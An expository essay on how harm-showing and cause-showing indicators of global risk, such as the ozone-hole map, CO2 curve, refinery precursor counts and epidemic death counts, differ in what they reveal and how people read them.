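# Harm-showing and cause-showing indicators of global risk

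## Where an indicator sits between a cause and its damage

An indicator is a measurement that people read as a sign of something larger. A doctor, for example, infers an infection from a patient's temperature. Indicators of global risk are signs of dangers too large or too slow for anyone to observe directly, such as climate change or the threat of nuclear war. Governments, scientists and journalists use them to judge how serious a danger is and whether it is growing. Two of the best known describe the atmosphere. One is the map of the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists first reported in 1985. It shows the hole as a coloured patch that opens over the South Pole each southern spring. The other is the carbon dioxide curve, a line on a graph that has climbed since continuous measurements began in 1958.

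A map of the ozone hole shows where a protective layer has thinned. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs a harmful part of sunlight, so more of it reaches the ground where the ozone is thin. A graph of atmospheric carbon dioxide shows the buildup of a gas that is not toxic at the concentrations shown. To see the harm in the rising line, a viewer has to know that carbon dioxide traps heat, that the extra heat changes the weather, and that the changed weather damages crops, coasts and people's health.

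A harm-showing indicator is a number or image that shows damage to people, or to something that protects them. A cause-showing indicator shows a driver of damage, and the viewer has to infer the damage. A driver is an activity, substance or stock whose growth raises the risk, such as coal burning, the carbon dioxide already in the air, or the warheads in a national arsenal.

The difference between harm-showing and cause-showing indicators matters because a measurement changes what states do only after several stages. Someone has to detect the danger, the public has to understand it, someone has to identify its cause, negotiators have to act, and lawyers have to write a limit. An indicator can work well at one of these stages and badly at another. A count of deaths needs little explaining, but no treaty can order a country to have fewer deaths from a gas that every country emits. A treaty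 can limit how many tonnes of the gas a country emits, although most people find that figure hard to interpret.

### The chain used in environmental reporting

Environmental statisticians have sorted indicators by their distance from the damage since the 1970s. Stanners, Bosch and colleagues (2007), in *Frameworks for Environmental Assessment and Indicators at the EEA*, trace the practice to Anthony Friend and David Rapport, two scientists at Statistics Canada. Their 1979 scheme separated the stress on an ecosystem, its state, and its own reaction, such as an algal bloom after nutrients run into a lake. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted the scheme only without the ecosystem's reaction, and "response" came to mean what society does instead.

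The result was the pressure-state-response scheme, which the OECD (1993) used to organise a core set of indicators for reviewing its members' environmental records. Human activities exert pressures on the environment, the pressures change its state, and society responds with policies that feed back on the pressures. Statistical offices and the builders of large computer models of acid rain and climate soon wanted finer divisions, and a five-link version came into use. The European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body, took it up after a Dutch institute set out the case in a 1995 report. Its standard published account came in 1999, when Smeets and Weterings (1999), in *Environmental indicators*, defined the links for the agency. The initials of the five give the scheme its name, DPSIR:

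- Driving forces are social, demographic and economic developments, such as population growth and rising consumption. The number of private cars in Oslo is an example.
- Pressures are what those developments release into the environment or take from it: emissions, the extraction of resources, the use of land.
- State is the quantity and quality of physical, biological and chemical phenomena in an area. Temperature, fish stocks and the concentration of carbon dioxide all belong here.
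- Impacts are the effects of a changed state on human health, ecosystems and materials.
- Responses are attempts to prevent, compensate for or adapt to the change. The share of cars with catalytic converters is a response indicator.

"Driving forces" in this scheme extend only as far as the economy, while a driver in the sense used above can also be an emission or a gas already in the air. Response indicators measure what society does about causes or damage, so they belong to neither category.

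Official reports mostly use indicators that sit nearer the cause than the damage. Smeets and Weterings reviewed the state-of-the-environment reports of European countries, in an inventory finished in the summer of 1997, and found that indicators of driving forces, pressures and states were the most common. Impact indicators appeared for only a few subjects, such as illness from pollutants, damage to forests and disturbance from noise. This is partly because, as the OECD noted, the condition of the environment can be difficult or very expensive to measure, so statisticians often use a measure of pressure instead. Indicators nearer the cause can also make it easier to hold a country accountable. The OECD considered the concentration of a greenhouse gas to be of limited use in judging a country's performance, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and nobody can assign the concentration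 to one country, as they can with emissions.

### Real quantities on the chain

The table sorts twelve quantities from four dangers into the scheme's boxes. The placements for ozone and climate follow those of the OECD and of Smeets and Weterings. The scheme was not designed for weapons or disease, so the last four placements are analogies. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the industrial chemicals that carry most of the damaging chlorine to the ozone layer, and UV-B is the band of ultraviolet light that the layer absorbs.

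| Danger | Quantity | Place on the chain | Steps still to come before people suffer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | CFC production | Pressure | Release, chlorine in the stratosphere, ozone loss, more UV-B at the ground, exposure, cancer | Cause-showing |
| Ozone loss | Chlorine in the stratosphere | State | Ozone loss, more UV-B at the ground, exposure, cancer | Cause-showing |
| Ozone loss | Ozone column over Antarctica | State | More UV-B at the ground, exposure, cancer | Harm-showing: damage to a protective layer |
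| Ozone loss | Skin cancer cases | Impact | None | Harm-showing |
| Climate change | CO2 emissions | Pressure | Higher concentration, warming, heat waves, exposure, death | Cause-showing |
| Climate change | CO2 concentration | State | Warming, heat waves, exposure, death | Cause-showing |
| Climate change | Global mean temperature | State | Heat waves, exposure, death | Borderline |
| Climate change | Heat deaths | Impact | None | Harm-showing |
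| Nuclear war | Warheads | Pressure | A conflict, a decision to fire, detonation, death | Cause-showing |
| Nuclear war | War deaths | Impact | None | Harm-showing |
| Epidemic | Infections | State | Severe illness, death | Both |
| Epidemic | Epidemic deaths | Impact | None | Harm-showing |

The official "state" category contains both harm-showing and cause-showing indicators. It includes chlorine in the stratosphere, which is a driver, and the ozone column, whose thinning is a kind of damage. The OECD grouped CFC concentrations, stratospheric ozone and ground-level UV-B under "environmental conditions", and remarked only that UV-B is "closer to effects". Knowing that a number is a state indicator is therefore little help in predicting how the public will react to it.

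The bottom rows complicate the distinction in other ways. An infection is both an illness and a source of further infections, so a case count measures harm and its cause together. Nuclear warheads cause war deaths only if someone decides to use them, whereas chlorine destroys ozone, and so contributes to cancer, whether or not anyone wants it to. No one has been killed in war by a nuclear warhead since 1945, so the annual count of war deaths doesn't measure the harm from warheads.

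### The ozone hole as damage to a shield

The ozone hole best shows that the distinction between harm-showing and cause-showing indicators is one of degree. The map shows the total amount of ozone above each point on the ground, in Dobson units. At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick. According to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, the thinnest ozone inside the hole in late September 2021 was close to 150 units (1.5 mm), compared with springtime values of about 350 units (3.5 mm) in the early 1970s.

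The ozone hole still contains ozone. NASA's *Maximum Ozone Hole Extent (1980-2004)*, an animation of satellite data, has a caption explaining that the hole "is not really a hole" but a region with less ozone than before. Its sharp edge on the map is a convention. NASA now draws the edge at 220 Dobson units (the older animation used 218) because no observation over Antarctica before 1979 fell below 220, and because direct measurements there link values that low to chlorine and bromine compounds. Drawing an edge turns a gradient into a region whose area can grow or shrink from year to year.

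The map of the ozone hole shows damage to something that protects people, not yet an injury to anyone, which is why the definition of a harm-showing indicator needs its second half. For a case of skin cancer to follow, more UV-B has to reach the ground, people have to be exposed to it, and their skin has to take enough damage to produce a tumour, usually years later. The hole also opens over Antarctica, which has almost no inhabitants. Maps of other protective things can be harm-showing in the same way. For example, a saltmarsh absorbs wave energy before it reaches the land behind, so a map of vanishing saltmarsh shows damage before any house has flooded.

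The second half of the definition could cover too much. With some ingenuity, one could describe almost anything as protecting somebody from something. A rise in carbon dioxide, for example, could count as damage to a protective climate. Two tests limit the category.

Where an indicator sits depends partly on whether its audience already regards what it shows as damage. Any audience sees a death as damage. People see thin ozone as damage once they have heard that the ozone layer shields them, which takes one sentence to explain. Few people except specialists see parts per million of carbon dioxide that way, and the specialists do so because they remember the steps that lead from it to harm. The answer can also differ between professions. A marine biologist already counts a damaged ecosystem as damage, while an economist may want to see the lost catch first. *The DPSWR Social-Ecological Accounting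 Framework* (Cooper, 2012) describes a European marine research project that tried to reserve the word "impact" for effects on human beings. The project's natural scientists kept using it for changes in ecosystems, and a successor project had to rename the category "welfare".

Stanners and colleagues count the collapse of fish in acidified Scandinavian lakes, the decline of seals in the Dutch Wadden Sea, and summer smog in Paris and Athens among the best-known state indicators to have provoked a political reaction. These cases fit this test well. They are formally classified one link before impact, in the same category as a gas concentration, but anyone who looked at a lake without fish saw harm. Stanners and colleagues hand-picked the examples and do not compare them with dying species that provoked no reaction, so the examples illustrate the test but do not prove it.

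The other test counts the causal steps that the reader must supply between the number and an injured person. As the table divides the process, there are six steps for CFC production, four for stratospheric chlorine and three for the ozone column. These counts depend on how finely the process is divided, so they can rank quantities within one danger but are much weaker for comparisons across dangers. Global mean temperature is also about three steps from a death, yet few people would call a rise of a tenth of a degree damage, as they would a hole in the ozone layer. Someone who has just been through a record heat wave might. When the two tests give different results, the number is a borderline case, and its effect will probably vary more with the audience than that of a death count or a stock of warheads.

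### Blurred boxes and causal networks

The boundaries between the official scheme's categories have caused trouble from the start, especially the one between state and impact. Smeets and Weterings list temperature as a state indicator, but a page later they illustrate a chain of impacts with warming as the primary effect, a rise in temperature as the secondary effect and a rise in sea level as the tertiary effect. Stanners and colleagues likewise give temperature as an example of state and then count average temperatures among the indicators of climate change impacts. The European Commission's *2008 Environment Policy Review* (2009) lists natural disasters linked to climate change under "state", beside global air temperature, although a flood that destroys a town is clearly an impact.

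Cooper would move damage to ecosystems from "impact" to "state" and keep the last link for human welfare alone. An economist could then compare what people gain from an activity with what they lose by it. The change would also put the ozone hole and the chlorine that caused it in different categories, because Cooper gives the concentration of chemical pollutants as an example of a pressure, while the thinning of the ozone would be a change of state. Skin cancer would fall under welfare, so the scheme would still have no single category for what the public sees as damage. In *DPSIR* (2016), marine researchers reviewed 152 publications on the original scheme and its relatives. They counted 25 derivative versions and found that the meanings of pressure, state and impact varied most. They still judged the basic sequence sound, provided that each study defines its terms.

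Niemeijer and de Groot (2008), in *A conceptual framework for selecting environmental indicator sets*, argue that real causes branch and merge, and that a set of parallel chains, one for each problem, hides this. Relabelling the links does not fix the problem. They propose replacing the chains with a causal network, a diagram of arrows in which three kinds of node deserve attention: root nodes, which have many arrows leading out; central nodes, which have many arrows passing through; and end-of-chain nodes, which have many arrows leading in.

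One example is nitrogen from fertiliser in Dutch surface water. Suppose an official counts fish to find out what effect the fertiliser is having. The fish population is a good overall indicator of the water's condition, but it also depends on phosphorus, fine sediment, toxic substances and temperature. The official can use local knowledge to rule out some of these (flat Dutch fields shed little sediment) and measure the rest separately to correct for them. Alternatively, the official can measure an earlier step in the causal chain, the concentration of nitrogen in the water, which the other causes of fish decline don't affect.

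Counts of human harm mostly sit at the end of the causal chain, where other factors also affect them. The number of skin cancers depends on the ozone layer, but also on holidays in the sun, the age of the population and how carefully doctors look. Heat deaths depend on housing and air conditioning as well as on heat. The European Environment Agency accepts in its *Digest of EEA indicators 2014* that an indicator can demonstrate a change without revealing the reasons for it. Drivers have the reverse problem, because one driver can contribute to several kinds of damage. CFCs destroy ozone and also trap heat, so the OECD listed their consumption as a pressure under both ozone depletion and climate change. A reader can't tell from a figure for CFC production alone how much of each to expect.

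The ozone hole is unusual because it is far enough along the causal network to be taken for damage, yet still has few possible causes. Defining the hole as ozone below 220 Dobson units narrows the causes further, since ozone that thin over Antarctica points to chlorine and bromine. But stratospheric temperature and the amount of sunlight reaching the polar region also control the hole's depth and size, so its area in one year is a poor measure of that year's chlorine, though a far better one than a count of skin cancers.

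In a causal network, an indicator can have several causes and no single fixed position, but the arrows still have a direction. Chlorine is upstream of ozone loss, which is upstream of skin cancer, even though skin cancer has other causes. Two quantities on the same path therefore still have an order, and one can be described as nearer to the damage. That description means much less for quantities on different paths, such as warheads and temperature, where it depends more on what the audience counts as damage.

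Niemeijer and de Groot also advise using state or impact indicators to learn how serious a problem is, and pressure and response indicators to learn how to control it. Official practice does not always follow the first part of this advice. When they compared the OECD's ozone indicators from 2001 with the European Environment Agency's from 2000, they found that the two lists had no indicator in common. Both lists ended at ultraviolet radiation and did not include a count of human illness.

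Stanners and colleagues add that state and impact indicators matter most while people are still trying to get a problem recognized. Once governments accept the problem, attention shifts to driving forces and pressures, because those are what policy can alter. Impact indicators become important again when the measures begin to cost money and people need reminding why they are paying. Stanners and colleagues are agency staff describing their own field, with greenhouse gas policy as their main example, and they offer no systematic test of this account. If they are right, a danger that lacks a harm-showing indicator is at a disadvantage both before it is recognized and when the measures against it begin to cost money.

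## How rarity, delay and thresholds limit what each kind of number can show

A count of harm can serve as a warning only if there is some harm to count and it appears while there is still time to act. Many global risks do not meet these conditions. The world might go a century without a nuclear war and then have one. In an epidemic, deaths occur weeks after infection. A gas can build up in the air for decades before anyone notices an effect. People who want an earlier or more frequent signal have to measure something nearer the cause.

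### Harm too rare to form a rate

Managers of oil refineries and gas plants face a small version of this problem. Most of all, they want to prevent explosions, but even a badly run plant may go many years without one. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, argues that a harm count measures safety only if the harm happens often enough, in the period of interest, to form a rate. If years go by without an event, nobody can calculate a meaningful yearly rate, and one event after many years without any does not show that safety has got worse.

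Whether a harm is frequent enough to calculate a rate depends on how wide an area is counted. A regulator can calculate a death rate for a whole industry, and a very large company may be able to calculate its own, but a single site may go for years without a death. Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, calls this a zoom effect. Site managers have to count something that happens more often. To judge the risk of an explosion, they can count precursor events, which are failures or near misses of a kind that can lead to a disaster but did not this time. One example is a loss of containment, in which flammable or toxic material escapes from a pipe or tank.

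An indicator can easily count the wrong events. Most injuries and deaths at these plants come from falls, vehicle accidents, electric shocks and other hazards that have little to do with the chemicals in the pipes, so the injury rate mainly shows how well managers control those hazards. Hopkins points out that no airline would treat its staff injury rate as a sign of how safely its planes fly. The Longford gas plant in Australia had an excellent record on injuries that led to time off work, but its managers handled the major hazards poorly, and the plant exploded.

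The same thing happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where there was an explosion in March 2005. According to official figures cited by Hopkins, the site's injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. For most of the workforce, 10% of the bonus depended on safety, measured by the number of recordable injuries, and 50% on cost-cutting. In 2004 the injury rate improved so much that BP made an extra payment to everyone at the site. Three people had died there that year, two of them in process accidents, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths.

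Over the same period, losses of containment at the refinery rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. These events were frequent enough to form a rate. If the leaks were independent of one another, chance would typically move a yearly count of 400 by about 20 in either direction, so a rise of 208 is far too large to be due to chance, though better reporting could explain part of it. BP had these counts, which pointed towards an explosion, but attached no consequences to them.

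### Leading, lagging and the limits of precursors

Safety specialists usually discuss these choices in terms of "leading" and "lagging" indicators. Leading indicators are supposed to warn of an accident and lagging ones to record it afterwards. Hopkins examined two influential documents and found that neither uses the terms consistently.

The 2007 report of the panel under James Baker, which reviewed BP's American refineries after the explosion, blamed BP for relying on lagging, after-the-fact measures. Hopkins argues that the panel misidentified the fault, and that BP's mistake was relying on injuries from the wrong kind of hazard. The panel itself mainly recommended a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging in its sense of the word. In one passage it tied "lagging" to injuries, incidents and property damage, but its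 examples also included alarm failures, even when nobody is hurt.

The other document was a 2006 guide from the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. It covers three kinds of measurement. For a plant's alarms, these are how many tests staff carry out on schedule, how many alarms fail those tests, and how many alarms fail in actual use. Under the guide's formal definitions, test failures are leading indicators, failures in use are lagging indicators, and the punctuality of the tests is neither. But most of the guide's examples treat punctuality as leading, and another treats both test failures and failures in use as lagging.

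Hopkins concludes that the labels matter little. He would rather count failures in use than the other two, because in these cases a potential accident has already got past some of the barriers against it. Where such failures are too rare to count, managers should move back towards the cause only as far as they must to find something countable. Where harm is frequent, the harm count is the better test, as in Chinese coal mining, where by his figure accidents killed well over 10,000 miners a year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody would conclude that the mines had become safer.

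Hopkins gives another reason to choose indicators that are close to the harm. When managers' pay depends on an indicator, they have an incentive to improve the indicator rather than safety. They can raise the number of people trained by shortening the course, and do so in good conscience, but they would have to lie to lower a count of failed equipment without fixing the equipment.

Counts of precursors became standard in the industry after Texas City. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, recommends four tiers of indicator in *Process Safety Metrics* (2018). The top tier includes releases that lead to a death, or to a fire or explosion that costs the company at least $100,000. Below it come smaller releases, then near misses, then measures of how well managers run the safety system. CCPS draws the tiers as a triangle with the rare disasters at its tip,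 which could easily lead a reader to suppose that reducing the smaller events below will also reduce the disasters.

That inference has little support. In *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (2024), Mazri traces the triangle to research on workplace injuries and notes that nobody has shown such a linear relationship for process accidents. If an explosion would come from a rare combination of faults, a plant could halve its small leaks and leave the chance of an explosion almost unchanged. A count of precursors supplies more events to count, but it has some of the weakness of a cause-showing indicator, because the observer has to assume a link between those events and the disaster.

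Some of the most useful precursors are never counted. Before the Longford explosion, part of the plant became abnormally cold, and Hopkins argues that the managers should have taken this as a warning. An event this unusual may happen only once, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate, but an investigator can still learn a good deal from it about how the plant might fail.

### What a clean record can rule out

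Often there are no disasters to count and no good precursors either, so the only evidence is the number of years without a disaster. That evidence is weaker than it looks. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, independently of other years, the chance of 20 years without a disaster is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

In a much safer world, where the yearly chance was 0.1%, the chance of 20 clean years would be about 98%. Someone who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely should, after 20 clean years, lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 41% (0.67 divided by the sum of 0.67 and 0.98).

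Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for the highest risk that a clean record leaves plausible. Let p be the chance of a disaster on each occasion and n the number of occasions so far, none of which has produced one. The conventional upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 20 clean years the bound is 3/20, or 15% a year (the exact figure is 13.9%), so the record cannot rule out a risk of one disaster every seven years or so. Lowering the bound to 2% would take about 150 clean years, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

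The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear attack give an upper bound of just under 4% on the yearly chance of one. At that rate, an attack in the next 20 years would be about as likely as not. The actual risk may be far lower, but the absence of attacks alone cannot show that it is.

The n in the rule stands for exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, which can increase with more places as well as more time. A company with 150 similar refineries could learn as much from one accident-free year as a single refinery could from 150 such years, which is the arithmetic behind the zoom effect. There is only one planet, so nobody can collect more evidence about a global disaster this way.

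The rule also assumes that the risk is constant. If the driver has been growing, most of the years without an event come from a time when the risk was lower, so the bound for the coming year should be higher than 3/n. This makes an event-free record least informative about new dangers that are growing fast.

### Damage that arrives late

A harm may be common enough to count and still appear too late. The lag is the time between a change in the driver and the damage it produces. If the driver is growing, today's damage comes from an earlier time when the driver was smaller.

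If a driver doubles every d days and the damage it causes appears L days later, the driver doubles L/d times in that time. When the damage appears, the driver is 2^(L/d) times as large as it was when it caused that damage.

In an epidemic where new infections double every 3 days and deaths follow infection by 21 days, daily infections grow 128-fold (2^7) during the lag. If one infected person in a hundred dies, then on a day with one death, about 100 people caught the disease three weeks earlier and about 12,800 are catching it now. If a government stopped every new infection that day, daily deaths would still climb to about 128 over the next three weeks. Anyone who judged the policy by the death count alone would think for three weeks that it was failing.

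This calculation assumes that every lag is identical and growth is unchecked, so real epidemics will not match it exactly. The factor depends on the ratio of the lag, L, to the doubling time, d. With the same 21-day lag but infections doubling every week, it drops from 128 to 8. Even a lag of several years may matter little if the driver grows slowly. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, report that air takes five to seven years to travel from the tropics through the stratosphere to the region where the hole forms. They put the growth of CFC emissions in the early 1970s at 9% a year. At that rate, emissions double about every eight years and grow by a factor of only about 1.7 during a six-year lag.

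For CFCs, delay causes the larger problem after people act. The two most common CFCs last an average of 52 and 102 years in the atmosphere, according to Douglass and colleagues. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. For most of this century, therefore, a map of the damage will show a hole even though governments have already dealt with its main cause.

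### When people steer by the death count

An epidemic's death count records damage late, but it can also affect the epidemic's course, because people change their behaviour when they see it. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) modelled this feedback in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* to explain why COVID-19 deaths in many American states fell much more slowly than they had risen. Simpler forecasts had assumed a symmetrical peak.

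They started from a standard model that divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead. In the standard version, new infections per day equal βSI, where S is the susceptible share of the population, I is the infectious share, and β is the rate at which the disease spreads when nobody takes precautions. Weitz and colleagues divided this by a term that grows with the number of deaths:

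new infections per day = βSI / [1 + (δ/δc)^k]

Here δ is the current daily death rate. The constant δc is the death rate at which people's caution cuts transmission in half, since the denominator is then 2. The exponent k sets how sharply people react near that level. With a large k, people ignore death rates well below δc and respond strongly to rates above it.

The equation leads to a plateau. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, and an infectious person who took no precautions would infect R0 others on average. With precautions the number is R0 / [1 + (δ/δc)^k]. The epidemic holds steady when this equals 1, which happens when (δ/δc)^k = R0 − 1, or

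δ = δc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

If deaths fall below this level, people relax and infections rise again, and the reverse happens if deaths go above it. In one set of simulations, Weitz and colleagues used a population of 10 million, an R0 of 3 and a δc of 50 deaths a day. With these values, the formula gives a plateau of 100 deaths a day for k = 1, about 71 for k = 2 and about 59 for k = 4.

Such a plateau can last for years. With k = 2 and a 1% death rate among the infected, 71 deaths a day correspond to about 7,100 new infections a day. An epidemic with an R0 of 3 begins to die out from immunity alone once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease, which would take more than two and a half years at that pace. In the model, a public that responds only to current deaths keeps them near the number it will tolerate rather than ending the epidemic, and doubling δc doubles the plateau.

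The lag between infection and death makes it harder for people's caution to hold deaths steady. Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay before death to their model and varied its average length from 7 to 28 days. Deaths swung above and below the plateau, and longer stays produced larger swings. People relaxed because deaths were low, and by the time the resulting infections led to deaths, many more deaths were on the way. People then stayed cautious too long, because deaths remained high for weeks after infections had dropped.

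A delay in the public's reaction can have the same effect even if people watch infections instead of deaths. *Time-delayed SIS epidemic model with population awareness* (Agaba, Kyrychko and Blyuss, 2017) models a disease that gives no immunity, in a population that learns of it from reported cases, awareness campaigns and other people. Under some conditions in the model, infection stays at a steady level if people act on the information quickly, but rises and falls in repeated waves if the delay exceeds a critical length. An earlier indicator lets people learn of the danger sooner, but they may still be slow to act on it.

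Whether people watch daily deaths or the running total also matters. When Weitz and colleagues had simulated people respond to cumulative deaths as well as daily deaths, the epidemic declined quickly after its peak. Cumulative deaths can't fall, so they give people no reason to relax.

Real behaviour did not fit the simple version of the model. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths in 17 American states, up to June 2020, with Google's data on how much people were moving around. If people had been adjusting their behaviour to the death count, they would have moved around least when deaths peaked. In most of the states, mobility began to rise while deaths were still rising. Washington State followed the expected pattern and New York nearly did. The researchers could reproduce the more common pattern by adding to the model both fatigue with restrictions, which grows as deaths accumulate, and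 lasting precautions such as masks. They offer this as a proof of concept. Other explanations are possible, because mobility data do not show whether people moved around more because they were tired of restrictions or because governments lifted lockdowns early.

### The chlorine threshold

In these epidemic calculations, more infections always mean more deaths later. Other drivers may have a threshold below which they do little damage and above which the damage grows quickly. A harm-showing indicator then stays flat as the driver approaches the threshold, so the driver can look harmless.

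Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, told a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the ozone hole had surprised everyone. Chlorine over Antarctica had been rising slowly for decades from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion. By his account, it tripled "with no impact whatsoever on ozone", and when it passed 2 parts per billion the ozone collapsed. He concluded that nature does not always provide early warnings, and that other human interference with natural cycles could cause similar surprises.

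Later research supports only part of this account. In *Antarctic ozone depletion between 1960 and 1980* (2016), Langematz, Schmidt and colleagues asked how much of the damage had happened before 1980, the usual starting date. To separate the effect of chlorine from that of temperature, they fitted an equation to springtime ozone over Antarctica:

ozone = a × C² + b × C + c × T + d

C is the combined amount of chlorine and bromine, T is how far the temperature departs from normal, and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The squared term lets the curve stay flat at low chlorine and fall steeply at higher levels. With only a straight-line term, the equation would have shown some loss before 1980 even if there had been none.

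The fit to the observations gave a chemical ozone loss of about 77 Dobson units between 1960 and 1980, out of 136 by 2000, so 56% of the loss came before the supposed collapse. When Langematz and colleagues applied the same method to 17 computer models of the atmosphere, every model showed some loss before 1980, with shares from 26% to 50%. Few people noticed at the time because the lower stratosphere over Antarctica happened to warm during those two decades. The warming raised ozone and offset much of the loss from chlorine, so the raw measurements changed little.

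The estimate from observations is less certain than the one from models, because it relies on four ground stations for the years before satellites. But both are evidence against a sharp threshold. In the models, about a third of the rise in chlorine and bromine between 1960 and 2000 had occurred by 1980, along with a roughly proportionate share of the ozone loss, between a quarter and a half. If there had been a sharp threshold near the 1980 level, almost none of the loss would have occurred by then. Damage had therefore occurred without anyone seeing it, and Benedick was wrong to say there was none.

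The chemistry also suggests that ozone destruction accelerates as chlorine rises, with no single starting point. Douglass and colleagues explain that much of the destruction over Antarctica begins when two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine. Because the reaction needs two of them, its rate rises with the square of their concentration. If chlorine monoxide rises in proportion to total chlorine, an increase in total chlorine from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion makes the reaction about 11 times as fast, and a further increase to the peak of about 3.5 roughly triples that rate.

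Antarctic ozone has something closer to a threshold in temperature. The reactions that release chlorine from its inactive forms occur in clouds that form in the polar stratosphere at around −80 °C. The Arctic has similar levels of chlorine but warmer winters. As of 2014, according to Douglass and colleagues, nobody had measured an ozone column there below 180 Dobson units, while values that low are routine in Antarctica. Nobody could have told from chlorine levels alone which pole had the ozone hole.

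Whether damage follows a steep curve or starts at a threshold affects what counts as success. If there had been no damage before 1980, returning ozone to its 1980 level would be a full recovery. Langematz and colleagues consider that return a useful milestone but note that the ozone layer had already lost a good deal of ozone by then.

At high chlorine levels, the ozone hole again stops tracking its cause. *Decadal evolution of the Antarctic ozone hole* (Jiang, Yung and Zurek, 1996) found that ozone loss slowed at the end of the 1980s, although chlorine was still rising. By the middle of that decade there was enough chlorine to destroy most of the ozone in the isolated air at the centre of the hole. Once nearly all the ozone in a layer has gone, extra chlorine can remove little more. The ozone column over Antarctica therefore indicated chlorine levels best in the middle of their range, and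 much less well before the damage could be distinguished from the effects of weather and after it was nearly complete.

Weather now dominates year-to-year changes in the ozone hole. The October 2006 hole was the largest on record in satellite observations and the 2012 hole was one of the smallest in 20 years, yet Douglass and colleagues put the fall in chlorine between them at less than 5%. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, an unusually powerful ring of polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, as NOAA (2026) reported in November. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica had by then fallen by about a third from their peak, relative to the level before the hole. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical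 levels of 2000, a difference that cannot be observed directly.

### Precise causes with uncertain effects

Measuring the driver avoids many of these problems. Scientists can measure a gas long before it has hurt anyone, without waiting for rare events. Douglass and colleagues recount that by 1971, James Lovelock and his co-workers had found that the amount of the two most abundant CFCs in the air nearly matched all that industry had ever produced. That was 14 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Few global risks have had a driver that scientists could track so completely and so early.

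Scientists could not tell from the amount of CFCs how much damage to expect. A 1982 assessment by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. Three years later, British scientists reported that October ozone over Antarctica had already dropped by about 30%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the forecast was global and the measurement covered one region in one month. But according to Douglass and colleagues, no study had predicted that the lower stratosphere over Antarctica would be sensitive to chlorine. Researchers had expected the main losses about 40 kilometres up, roughly twice as high as the layer where the Antarctic ozone disappeared.

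Benedick recalled that the computer models gave "varying, sometimes contradictory predictions each time they were refined", and that they predicted no global ozone loss for at least the next 20 years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Governments that wanted to act could not say which forecast was right, so those that wanted to delay could cite the most reassuring one. Measuring CFCs more accurately would not have resolved this, because the uncertainty was about the chemistry linking CFCs to ozone loss.

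In this case, researchers found the missing chemistry by studying the damage. Explorers had reported the polar clouds since about 1900, and chemists had known since the 1970s that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. But researchers didn't work out that the clouds were releasing the chlorine until after they discovered the ozone hole.

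## How people read numbers about damage and numbers about causes

The scientists who compile an indicator usually know how it relates to damage. Most other people see it in a news story, with little explanation, and have to decide for themselves whether it is bad news. Psychologists have tested how people respond to such numbers, mostly with climate graphs, charity appeals and disease statistics. None of the experiments below directly compares the ozone map with the carbon dioxide curve, but several compare numbers that differ in similar ways.

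### A lake that stopped freezing

The closest comparison comes from *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told nearly 800 Americans about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. Half the participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated the data so that the trend was equally strong in both graphs. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town.

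People who saw the lake graph gave an average rating of 7.5, and people who saw the temperature graph gave 6.6, according to *Graphs that make the frog jump*, SciComm Bites' summary of the research. Liu and colleagues put the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which is moderate. With an effect of that size, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the town had warmed more, although their graph showed no temperatures. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 235 people, using records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 for the lake group and 6.7 for the temperature group.

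The lake graph differs from the temperature graph in two ways, either of which could explain the result. It shows a consequence that people care about, the loss of the ice they skate on. It also has only two possible values for each winter, frozen or not frozen.

Liu and colleagues favour the yes-or-no explanation. They asked about 400 people in a further experiment whether the pattern clearly changed at some point. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% said it did, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who noticed a change gave higher ratings. The researchers conclude that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of a sudden shift. But they could not randomly assign who noticed a change, and someone already worried about the climate might be more likely both to see a shift and to give a high rating.

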